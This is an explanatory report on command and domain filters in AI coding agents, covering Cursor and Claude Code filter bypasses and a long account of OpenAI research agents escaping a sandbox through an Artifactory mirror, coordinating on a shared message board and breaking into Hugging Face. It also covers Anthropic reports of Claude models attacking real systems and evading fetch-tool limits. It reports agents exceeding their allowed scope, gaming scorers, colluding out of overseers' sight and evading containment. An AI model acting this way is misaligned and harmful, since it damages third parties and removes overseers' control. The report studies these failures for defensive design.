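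Cursor fixed the problem by requiring approval for any command that the server's parser cannot classify. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to the parser as well as to the user's list. Before version 2.3, the list followed that principle, but a separate check let some commands run without asking the user. Lisichkin's employer, Pillar Security, reported the problem in August 2025, and Cursor released the fix in January 2026.

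Cursor does not regard these flaws as failures of a security feature. It told HiddenLayer that the allowlist is "best-effort, not a security boundary", and it has made the same point in its documentation for at least a year. In October 2025 Cursor wrote that it did not consider the allowlist "to be a security control", and in May 2026 it called the allowlist "not a security guarantee". On the current page, Cursor describes all the settings for running commands automatically as guardrails rather than a hard boundary.

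This position accurately reflects what the filter can do, and it fits a feature meant mainly to spare users repetitive questions. But users who want a boundary need something other than the allowlist to provide it. In practice, Cursor treated the reports as vulnerabilities, fixing all three flaws and publishing advisories for at least two. HiddenLayer and Pillar Security sell protection for AI systems and gain business from alarming reports, but Cursor's fixes make their findings more credible.

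### A blocklist inside Claude Code's allowlist

Claude Code lets users and their employers write rules that allow a command, deny it, or require the user's approval. According to a University of Vermont guide, the program checks deny rules first, then approval rules, then allow rules. It also has a built-in list of commands that normally only read data, which it runs without asking for approval.

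An August 2025 advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), reports that this list was initially an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". An attacker who could get text into the agent's context could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without asking the user for approval. The filter parsed the commands correctly, but the list permitted too much, as an entry in a content security policy can permit more than its author realised.

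Most of the other flaws in the command check came from misreading commands. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* describes an error in reading `echo`, a command that normally just prints text. The error let an untrusted command run without a prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64755* (November 2025) describes an error in reading `sed`, a text-editing command, that allowed writing to any file on the machine. The security company Corgea lists 27 Claude Code advisories in *@anthropic-ai/claude-code*. Judging by their titles, about eight concern shell commands that got past a check on what they could run or write.

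The official description of CVE-2025-66032, a vulnerability in Claude Code, attributes it to "errors in parsing shell commands" (GitLab, *CVE-2025-66032*, 2025). These errors let an attacker get past the read-only check and run arbitrary code. Anthropic fixed them in version 1.0.93.

RyotaK (2026), the engineer who reported these flaws, writes in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* that Claude Code had an allowlist of read-only commands but checked their arguments against a blocklist. Many of these commands have options that do more than read, so Anthropic had tried to list the dangerous patterns. RyotaK found eight ways past that blocklist. Anything the blocklist missed was approved because the command itself was on the allowlist, so the combination was only as strong as the blocklist.

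RyotaK also says that Anthropic responded by "introducing an allowlist approach instead of the previous blocklist approach". The advisory confirms the flaw and the fixed version but mentions neither kind of list. Praetorian, another security company, separately reports that Claude Code's command check had relied on blocklists of text patterns, and that two firms had independently found ways around them. Two sources therefore describe the old design as a blocklist, but only RyotaK describes the new one as an allowlist. RyotaK dealt with Anthropic over the fix and is probably right, though RyotaK's employer sells security testing and the article ends by advertising it.

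An allowlist of command names can still permit too much, because one command may do several things. Claude Code users could write a rule allowing `find`, a command that searches for files. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, that rule also approved the command's options for deleting files and starting other programs. A developer who allowed a search tool probably did not mean to allow deletion. Anthropic changed this on April 17, 2026, and since version 2.1.113 the rule no longer approves those options automatically.

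### Deny rules that did not hold

Deny rules matter most to users who want certain files or commands to stay off limits whatever else they permit. An organisation can also set deny rules that its employees cannot override. In October 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) reported that Claude Code did not apply these rules properly to symbolic links. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so opening the link opens the other file. If a user had denied the agent access to a file, the agent could still read it through any link it found to that file. stack.watch's *Claude Code &lt;=1.0.119* (2025) lists 1.0.120 as the fixed version.

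NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026) describes the same kind of failure four months later, when deny rules in versions before 2.1.7 missed a file that the agent reached through a symbolic link. The record doesn't show whether the earlier repair was incomplete or a later change undid it. It rates the severity as low, at 2.3 out of 10, perhaps because a suitable link has to exist already.

A filter can avoid this fault by following every link to the actual file and checking that file's location against the rules, much like looking up a host name before checking its IP address. This works because a name in a file system, unlike one in a shell, refers to something definite.

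Claude Code's deny rules for commands had a gap similar to the one tumeden complained about in Cursor. Some programs, called wrappers, start another program in a particular way, such as with higher privileges or at regular intervals. Before version 2.1.113, a deny rule could miss a forbidden command placed after a wrapper's name. Anthropic fixed this by making the rules recognise several common wrappers "and similar" ones, but the fix relies on a list, so a wrapper missing from it could reopen the gap. Anthropic also limits what users can permanently approve for some wrapped commands, and the prompt offers only one-time approval for them.

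Two other faults did not depend on how a rule was worded. Developers can give Claude Code a hook, a small program that runs at set points and can change a command while the agent is asking for permission. Until version 2.1.110, Claude Code did not check the changed command against the deny rules, so the shell could receive a command the filter had not approved, just as a redirect can change a web address after a URL filter has checked it. In April 2026, IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) reported that when a command had very many parts, Claude Code asked the user for approval instead of enforcing the deny rules.

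### The lists of permitted domains

Claude Code also restricts which websites the agent can contact without asking. It has two lists, one for its built-in web fetch tool and one for shell commands that run in its sandbox. Researchers found two flaws in each.

Claude Code's fetching tool approved certain well-known documentation sites in advance. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) explains that the tool checked only whether a domain name began with a name on the list. Because the end of a domain name identifies its owner, an attacker could register a domain that began with a trusted site's name, and Claude Code would contact the attacker's server without asking the user. Anthropic fixed the comparison in version 1.0.111. Praetorian notes that an Anthropic tool server for working with files had the same flaw in how it checked folder names.

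GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (June 2026) reported that Claude Code's approval of Hugging Face was too broad. It covered every page on the site, where anyone can publish AI models. Hugging Face counts downloads, so an attacker who controlled some files there could make the agent request them in a pattern that encoded private data in the counts. The data would reach the attacker even though the agent contacted only a permitted site. The flaw was present from version 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

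The shell sandbox sends network traffic through a proxy that checks each destination against an allowlist. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reports that the sandbox did not properly enforce its network limit when the user had permitted no domains, which is the strictest setting. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the sandbox treated this setting, meant to block all outgoing traffic, as permission for everything, and Anthropic released a fix on November 26, 2025.

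SecurityWeek describes a second flaw, which researcher Aonan Guan reported in April 2026. The proxy and the operating system could parse the same malformed host name differently, so the proxy approved one destination and the operating system connected to another. The flaw had existed since the sandbox became generally available on October 20, 2025.

Guan complains that Anthropic did not give this flaw a CVE number or mention it in the release notes. Anthropic replied that its security team had found the problem first, published the fix in the sandbox's code on March 27 and shipped it on March 31, three days before Guan's report. Both accounts can be true. Guan's objection about notice is stronger for the earlier flaw, because the advisory for that one named a software library that most Claude Code users have never heard of. A team that had chosen the strictest setting could not easily have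 learned that it had run without a network limit for five weeks.

Claude Code 2.1.113 added a list of denied domains to the shell sandbox, which blocks them even when a broader allowlist entry would permit them. This is useful for excluding known exceptions, such as one section of a large company's website. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face leak because, according to Anthropic, the fetching tool follows Claude Code's permission rules, not the sandbox's domain settings.

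### Limits that the operating system enforces

A command filter allows or blocks a command based on what its text suggests it will do. An operating system can instead restrict the command while it runs. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that works this way. The user specifies which files and domains commands may access, and the operating system enforces those limits on each sandboxed command and every program it starts.

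The operating system checks access when a program tries to open a file. By then the shell has removed the quotation marks and decoded or expanded everything else, so disguising the command doesn't help. None of Backslash Security's four classes of bypass changes which file the program tries to open. URL filters that check the IP address at the moment of connection work for the same reason.

Such a sandbox cannot replace every use of a command filter. The user who put npm on Cursor's denylist wanted to stop the agent from starting a server, and a server may run within the sandbox's file and network limits. A sandbox also cannot distinguish useful edits in a project folder from the deletion of an important file there. A text filter can express preferences like these, and its occasional failures do little harm.

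The operating system's limits also apply to only some of an agent's actions. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow the permission rules instead. The reading tool can therefore still open a file that the user has blocked in the sandbox, unless a deny rule also blocks it. Hooks and tool servers on the same machine run with the user's full access. To put one boundary around everything, a developer has to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container or a virtual machine.

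The network part of the sandbox also still relies on text comparison. The operating system can force all traffic from a command through the proxy, but the proxy allows or blocks that traffic by checking host names. Both flaws that SecurityWeek describes were failures of that check, and they left the limits on files intact.

Operating-system sandboxes have also had flaws. vuln.today's *Claude Code* lists one from June 2026 that let a malicious project escape the sandbox on a Mac. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163. Claude Code has an option for running a command outside the sandbox, and until version 2.1.113 the agent could use it without the required permission prompt.

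Cursor has moved in the same direction. In March 2026 a user complained that Cursor ignored the allowlist whenever its sandbox was on. The reply in the forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled* acknowledged that the settings page was confusing but confirmed that the sandbox "is meant to replace the allowlist". The sandbox lets commands write freely within the project folder, blocks writes elsewhere and filters network destinations. On Windows, Cursor's log described the network blocking as only "best-effort".

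By June 2026 Cursor was combining the two methods. A copy of its documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026) describes a mode in which allowlisted commands run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest. Because allowlisted commands skip that review, a harmful command that Cursor misreads as allowlisted could still run without the user's approval.

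## OpenAI's evaluation sandbox, May to July 2026

Cursor and Claude Code can ask the user when they cannot tell whether a command is safe, but OpenAI's research agents had nobody to ask. OpenAI ran them in very large numbers and relied on sandboxes to keep many of them off the internet. Between May and July 2026, agents got out of those sandboxes through a server that supplied software packages, and in July some of them broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, 2026, gives the fullest account of the causes.

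### A sandbox with a shared service

OpenAI used the sandboxes for both training and evaluation. Each run had its own container, which kept its files and programs separate from those of other runs. An agent typically had a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container and varied the settings by task. It intended some runs to have no internet access and gave others limited browsing or package installation.

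Programmers usually download packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from public registries on the internet. OpenAI did not want its containers to contact those registries, so it ran package mirrors inside its own network. The relevant mirror was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. When an agent needed a package, Artifactory could fetch it from the registry, keep a copy and pass it on. OpenAI writes that this reduced direct outside access and made installation more reliable. Some runs could also use a service called WebCache to read web pages under central rules.

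Artifactory was a permitted intermediary, a service that a sandbox is allowed to contact and that can itself contact other systems. Like the server behind a link preview, it fetched things from the internet at somebody else's request. An agent that could make it fetch something other than a package would have internet access through server-side request forgery. Artifactory also stored files, and many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

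In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) considers this design the real failure. Horatau argues that OpenAI isolated the agents from each other but gave them all access to one component with a network connection, a mistake engineers have been making with sandboxes for over 30 years. That shared access was enough for the agents to communicate, but to reach the internet they also needed flaws in Artifactory that its maker did not know about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox. But the design was safe only if a large general-purpose product had no such flaws, which was a lot to assume.

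### From a missing file to the internet

On May 8 an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent searched for a workaround for a long time before trying server-side request forgery (SSRF) against Artifactory, one of the few tools it had. The attempt failed but happened to leave a file on the server.

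Four days later another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note on Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had used SSRF to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this around then. According to OpenAI, the leaders who later handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance.

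On June 11, OpenAI began training the model that did most of the later damage, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat conference. The model was experimental and never meant for release, and OpenAI was training it to be highly persistent. It had access to the same server and could benefit from the messages that earlier models had left there.

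On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used a different flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call team nevertheless advised that the run could continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the server, and the outage led to a fuller investigation.

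OpenAI took the server offline on July 5. That day and the next, it removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the types of requests agents could make. It also switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the message board. It reported the administrator flaw to JFrog and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

At first the repairs seemed to work. OpenAI's log for July 6 shows three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. About 35 hours later, just after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent opened a public web page. Agents also set up a new message board that day.

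Many of the agents were stuck on their tasks and guessed that Hugging Face might hold something useful. From July 10 to 13, they used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed and previously unknown flaws in the site's software. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials its agents had taken and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

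### Which controls were allowlists

| Control | Kind of rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No direct internet access from the container | Allowlist of a few internal services | Refused an agent's direct attempt on July 9 |
| Access to Artifactory | Entry on that allowlist | Agents used Artifactory to exchange messages and contact outside systems |
| Artifactory's own internet access | Intended only for packages | Agents reached unrelated websites |
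| Blocked paths, July 5 and 6 | Denylist | Agents used a different, unknown flaw by July 8 |
| Restricted request types, July 5 and 6 | Not specified by OpenAI | The types still permitted were enough to reach the internet |
| Removal of the shared credential | Permission withdrawn | Agents built a new message board without it |

The agent's failed attempt to contact the internet directly on July 9 is the best evidence that the outer allowlist worked. The agent had already taken full control of the virtual machine around its container, so no rule enforced inside that machine could have stopped it. OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked the attempt because they operated outside the machine. The agent then went through Artifactory, which those controls permitted.

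The entry for Artifactory had the same fault as a script host listed in a content security policy. OpenAI wanted its agents to be able to get packages, but the entry let them use everything Artifactory could do. OpenAI says the server had internet access for the "limited purpose of downloading and installing packages". Whatever rules enforced that limit did not stop Artifactory from contacting a public bug tracker and other unrelated sites for the agents.

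A second allowlist, naming the package registries that Artifactory could contact, would have enforced the limit. It would not have stopped the message board, which used only the server's storage, and it might not have stopped every leak, since anyone can upload to many public registries. OpenAI reports that the agents kept stolen data and attack software in a user's account on an outside platform for software packages. A stricter design would cut the mirror off from the internet and have staff copy approved packages onto it in advance, but researchers would have to wait whenever an agent needed a new package.

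WebCache is harder to classify. OpenAI lists the "use of prohibited destinations" among the risks its network controls addressed, which suggests that at least part of the policy was a denylist. On May 26, agents with access to WebCache set up a relay on a site that WebCache allowed, and the relay contacted other sites for them. An allowlist that included that site could have failed in the same way. OpenAI has found no evidence that the relay contributed to the July intrusion.

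### What blocking the known paths achieved

Blocking the vulnerable paths closed the hole that the investigators had found, which had given agents administrator rights. OpenAI records that further attempts to gain those rights failed on July 9. The repair kept agents from becoming administrators for about a week, until they did so again on July 13 through another unknown flaw.

The people handling the outage had not yet understood the separate problem of internet access, so the agents did not simply find a way past a repair of the SSRF flaw. The three failed attempts on July 6 suggest that the new restrictions had closed some earlier routes to the internet. The flaw that agents used on July 8 was new to both OpenAI and JFrog, so neither could have put it on a denylist.

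Advisories published on July 27 describe such flaws in how Artifactory handled five package formats. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65923* (2026) describes an SSRF weakness in the handling of packages for Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. stack.watch's *CVE-2026-65618 Artifactory URL Validation Exposes Internal Services* (2026) covers three more formats, and its *JFrog Artifactory Cargo* (2026) covers a fifth. OpenAI doesn't say which flaw let its agents out on July 8. Artifactory probably needs partly separate code to fetch each format, so programmers can repeat the same mistake in several places. Blocking paths one by one would have meant finding every instance before the agents did.

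On August 25, JFrog disclosed another SSRF flaw, in how Artifactory downloads from code repositories. Three days later it disclosed a critical flaw that could give an attacker administrator rights. Attackers were soon using the critical flaw, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). A firewall rule limiting which outside destinations Artifactory's machine could connect to would have restricted requests made through any of the SSRF flaws, whether or not anyone had discovered them.

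Artifactory also had a parser mismatch. In July, agents found that it could parse the same request one way to determine what to fetch and another way to determine the name for storing it. As a result, Artifactory stored content supplied by the agents under a trusted name. OpenAI found no sign that any run used the substituted content.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) concludes that speed of repair now matters most. Fast repairs help the next customer, but they could not have prevented the escape on July 8, because the agents were the first to find the flaw. JFrog's other advice, that operators should assume agents will find and use any resource they can reach, fits the case better.

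### Tasks that no model had solved

The evaluation behind the July events was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

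Some of the 198 may be merely very hard. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be attacked through the specified vulnerability. This range is higher than 22%, probably because agents sometimes retrieve a flag by another method, which OpenAI counts as correct.

METR also explains why such tasks led agents to Artifactory. An agent that cannot attack a program in the intended way often thinks of downloading another version of it or looking for instructions online. In this sandbox, requests for software went to Artifactory. An agent that examined the server closely could see traces of what other agents had been fetching and, from there, find the board.

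Persistence also depended on how long an agent could keep working. OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the board, and it gave some of them far more than its products allow. Agents stuck on impossible tasks would naturally use more of that allowance, so the data don't show how much of the probing came from being blocked and how much from having more time. Either way, a short trial on solvable tasks will make a sandbox look safer than it is. JFrog puts the computing time behind the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, far more than an ordinary security test would use.

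Many agents continued after they had a correct flag. They had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, but after reading the ExploitGym paper they concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the right vulnerability. The scorer in OpenAI's version did not check this, and OpenAI writes that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

METR concludes that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first announcement, on July 21, that they broke in to obtain test solutions. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. The model classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these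 classifications carefully, and many agents had both motives.

### Training rewarded probing

The models involved had started looking for unintended routes before ExploitGym. OpenAI reviewed their training and found that they had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings, especially when an expected tool or internet connection was missing or broken.

In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser was running with administrator rights, and used them to change the time directly. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read, and it found a flaw that let it copy the original. Both agents received a reward, which makes a model more likely to behave that way again.

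OpenAI reports that such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that contributed to the persistent model. It says only that this may have contributed to what the model did in July, and a rise during one run cannot prove that it did. OpenAI also trained the model while the first message board and the first routes to the internet were still available, so by July its agents were already familiar with the idea of using Artifactory for something other than its intended purpose.

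OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks during training, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. When an agent completes a faulty task by getting around a restriction, training rewards the behaviour that a sandbox is supposed to contain.

### Conditions that made the incident more likely

OpenAI had weakened the safeguards for these evaluations to measure the models' full abilities. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. The agents also ran without the instructions that OpenAI gives its commercial models and without the second model that can review risky actions. The tasks asked the agents to break into software, so an agent that attacked Artifactory strayed less from its instructions than an agent asked to edit a document would have.

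After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software. This is strong evidence that July's behaviour does not represent ordinary use of ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence about containment, because OpenAI gives the ratio without the underlying rates and because the number of agents also matters. METR counted about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. A hundredth of that is seven, and a single agent that finds a working route can share it with all the others through a message board.

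The earliest incidents also fit this explanation less well, because the agents involved had no cybersecurity task. The agent that first tried SSRF was filling in a spreadsheet, and the one that left the first request on the board was missing a database file. The SSRF attempt failed, but it shows that a blocked task can be enough to make an agent attack the server next to it.

OpenAI also reports that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring for these behaviours after learning what to look for, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch new ones.

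### The METR and Redwood Research assessment

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used that board during the period it examined. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the persistent research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

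The agents generally knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some refused to take part, and one vetoed another's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset asking for access. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely limited what agents did. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope and wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

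These findings rule out simple misunderstanding as the main cause, which matters for sandbox design. The instructions already told agents to use only the specified vulnerability, and many understood that limit but still worked around it. Clearer wording might have stopped some agents.

The investigation had substantial limits. The transcripts were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, and it cannot rule out that the model misled it about the behaviour of similar agents. OpenAI also set the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 as the formal starting date but says that nearly all its material dates from July 7 or later. The assessment did not cover the escapes in May, the origins of the behaviour in training, the quality of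 OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. The figures for unsolved tasks and the hundredfold reduction therefore rest on OpenAI's own analysis.

### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym from running and temporarily blocked all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. It cut off their access to Artifactory, then removed the mirror from that environment. Removing the mirror went further than the repairs of July 5 and 6 because it withdrew the permitted service instead of blocking the parts known to be faulty. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all work with the persistent model.

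For the longer term, OpenAI is restricting outbound access across its research systems to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. The restriction is also meant to cover indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links, which the earlier design had left open. High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine with two independent layers of network isolation, one for the sandbox and one for the cluster of machines that runs the sandboxes. An agent that took over its sandbox would still be subject to the cluster's rules. Additional controls are supposed to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

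OpenAI still lets high-risk runs use one kind of intermediary, a service that supplies stored copies of web content for particular workflows. It can also let other runs fetch live pages through this service, case by case. The company says it is isolating, restricting or replacing every supporting service that sandboxes can still reach. Whether that is enough will depend largely on what a service can contact when an agent finds a flaw in it.

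Other changes deal with the trigger. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. It expects staff to pause the run if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false.

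## Restrictions that Claude and other models worked around in 2026

OpenAI's announcement that its agents had broken into Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own test records for similar behaviour, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic published its findings and response in four reports, dated July 30, August 31, September 9 and October 9, 2026. The October report describes the mildest incidents but is the most relevant to filters, because Claude worked around a restriction in several incidents.

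Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these incidents into four categories:

- Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool.

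Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers the incidents much less severe than those it reported in July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company investigated itself and published neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic's report is therefore evidence that Claude sometimes works around restrictions, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

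### Short links and the fetch tool

A URL-shortening service issues a short web address that redirects visitors to a longer one. If a fetch tool checks only the address the model supplies, it checks the shortener's address and not the address of the page it will end up reading. Redirects got past URL filters in WordPress and LangChain in the same way.

The restriction may have had a different purpose, however. Those URL filters existed to keep a server away from particular machines, and the redirect led to a machine the filter would have refused. Anthropic's category refers to "limits in its fetch tool", not to a forbidden site. A limit on a URL's form, such as its length or permitted characters, does not ban any destination. If Claude used a short link to satisfy such a limit, it may have reached a page nobody had meant to block.

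Whether such a short link counts as a bypass depends on why the limit exists. The link does no harm if the limit only protects the tool from input it handles badly, but it could defeat a limit meant to restrict what an agent can send out as part of an address.

The tool has to apply its rule again after every redirect, as with a ban on destinations. Blocking the known shorteners would create another denylist, and anyone can set up a new shortener. Allowlisting a shortener would be worse, because that one entry would permit every page that someone can make a short link to.

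### Data behind a token or a fee

A website that charges for data or requires an access token uses a kind of allowlist, because it serves only people who have paid or whose software presents the right token. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but it protects the data only if the site enforces the rule on every route to the data. According to Rijo, Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. The fee was evidently not enforced on the route Claude used.

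Claude also reused access tokens, which are strings of characters that programs present to prove they have permission. A server that checks only whether a token is valid will accept it from any program, including one the token's owner did not authorize.

A sandbox rule about destinations could have prevented these incidents only by blocking the websites completely. Anthropic had turned on internet access in some of the tests it reviewed to grade Claude on real-world tasks. Neither an allowlist nor a denylist of destinations can express a rule such as "use this database, but pay first".

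The same limitation is clearer in the incident in which Claude submitted an invented tip through a police department's online form. Such forms are meant for public use, so a filter that permitted the website would have had no basis for blocking the submission.

### An environment left open by mistake

The incidents in the July and September reports did more damage, but no model had to break through a boundary to cause them. They all took place during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a practice system to retrieve hidden information, the flag. One outside partner built all the exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

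Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to the July 30 report as quoted by Willison (2026). That search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

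| Model | What led it beyond the exercise | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to publish a package that the fictional target would install | Fifteen outside machines installed its malicious package, and it used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | The practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into unrelated systems at neighbouring network addresses, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
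| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag on the practice target | It attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | It gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's personal information |

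The Mythos 5 incident did include a denylist bypass, although the list belonged to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and PyPI blocks some email providers. Mythos 5 tried many providers and spent a long time looking for a phone number to register with before it found a free, disposable email service whose domain PyPI had not blocked. It published its package about 1,400 actions into the run, and PyPI removed the package within an hour.

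In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. It revised that judgement in September. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to reasoning biased towards continuing the task and partly to recklessness. The open connection let the models reach real systems, but it only partly explains why they attacked them.

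### How often models repeated the behaviour

To compare models, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In one scenario, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside the stated scope. This scenario also reproduced behaviour from an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported from its testing of Mythos 5. A run counted as severely harmful if the model took an action such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another scenario gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox.

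| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, capture-the-flag scenario | Runs with an attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

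Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Anthropic's own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried more often. The newer models tried much less often. The models also rank differently in the two scenarios. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the sandbox boundary, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of the capture-the-flag runs, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

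None of these eight models attacked a simulated Hugging Face in a simplified re-creation of the events at OpenAI. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. This result supports the suspicion that OpenAI's faulty training tasks contributed to the July intrusion, although the simulation made the attack easy to measure willingness rather than skill.

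The rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. The program that ran the simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the tasks had no legitimate solution. In every capture-the-flag run with a severely harmful action, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic does not know how often real users give models tasks with similar conditions.

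### Where the sandbox held

*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic's August 31 report, describes how the company used automated monitors to search transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models for sandbox escapes and configuration mistakes. Among the evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources it was not supposed to reach. Models did use several misconfigurations, but none of these compromised a system outside the sandbox.

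This is evidence that a properly configured boundary can contain models that often try to cross one in simulations. But the models may not have tried hard to cross the real boundary, since most evaluation tasks presumably have a legitimate solution. The search may also have missed something, as the July search did.

The finding also depends on counting misconfigurations separately from escapes. The distinction is useful to engineers, because fixing a wrong setting is different from fixing a flaw in the sandbox software. But it makes no difference to the owner of an outside system, and the capture-the-flag incidents caused damage without any escape in this sense.

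### Limits that existed only in the prompt

According to Anthropic, none of the prompts in the four capture-the-flag incidents specified which systems were in scope. A prompt writer can add such a limit, but the sandbox enforces it only if someone also builds it into the network settings.

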